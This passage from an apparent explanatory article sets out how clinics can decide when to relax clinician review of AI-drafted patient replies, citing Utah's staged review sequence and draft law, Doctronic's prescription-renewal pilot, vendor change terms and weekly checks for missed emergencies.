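Before relaxing review for one kind of question, a clinic should write down the highest rate of harmful replies it would accept. If that rate is one in 1,000 and its auditor catches 80% of seeded errors, the clinic needs about 3,750 reviewed replies with no harmful ones. A clinic that can't collect that many should keep reviewing every reply, or relax review only where mistakes do little harm. It also needs a separate count for each subject, because good answers about fasting aren't evidence that answers about blood thinners are safe.

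The clinic can then follow Utah's sequence, in which clinicians first approve each reply before release, then check every reply afterwards, and later check only a sample. A draft Utah law may limit who can do this in the state. It would not count sampling, or checks made after the patient has seen the output, as meaningful review. Systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review would need a special agreement with the state.

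Some events should bring closer review back:

| Sign | What may have happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or threshold | The clean record belongs to the old system | Approve every reply before release and start a new count |
| A new patient group | The AI makes errors that earlier patients never exposed | Approve that group's replies before release and count them separately |
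| Falling review times | Drafts have improved, messages are easier or clinicians have stopped checking | See whether clinicians still open the chart, then plant seeds |
| A missed emergency | The software or the reviewer fails on a whole class of messages | Restore full review for that class the same day and search for similar messages |

Even a seemingly minor adjustment to the AI can invalidate its record of good approvals. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that physicians thought it had escalated unnecessarily. That may well be sensible, but the AI would then be approving kinds of renewals it had previously escalated, and its record of approvals would include no such cases. Physicians should review those renewals before release, even if the pilot no longer requires this for other renewals.

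A clinic can only respond to a model update if it knows about it. Nolla's agreement requires all parties to approve in writing any change to its agreed methods and safety protocol. A clinic could ask its vendor for the same terms on changes to the model and the prompt. Utah's draft law would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool is running, which patients they use it on and who is told when it fails.

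Missed emergencies are the hardest sign to detect, because a patient who goes to hospital may never tell the clinic about the earlier message. In Doctronic's pilot, pharmacists provide one outside check because they can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician. Each week, a portal clinic could take its list of patients who visited an emergency department and read the messages they had sent in the preceding seven days. The man on warfarin would be on that list with a bleeding ulcer, and the clinic would find his message among the refill requests.
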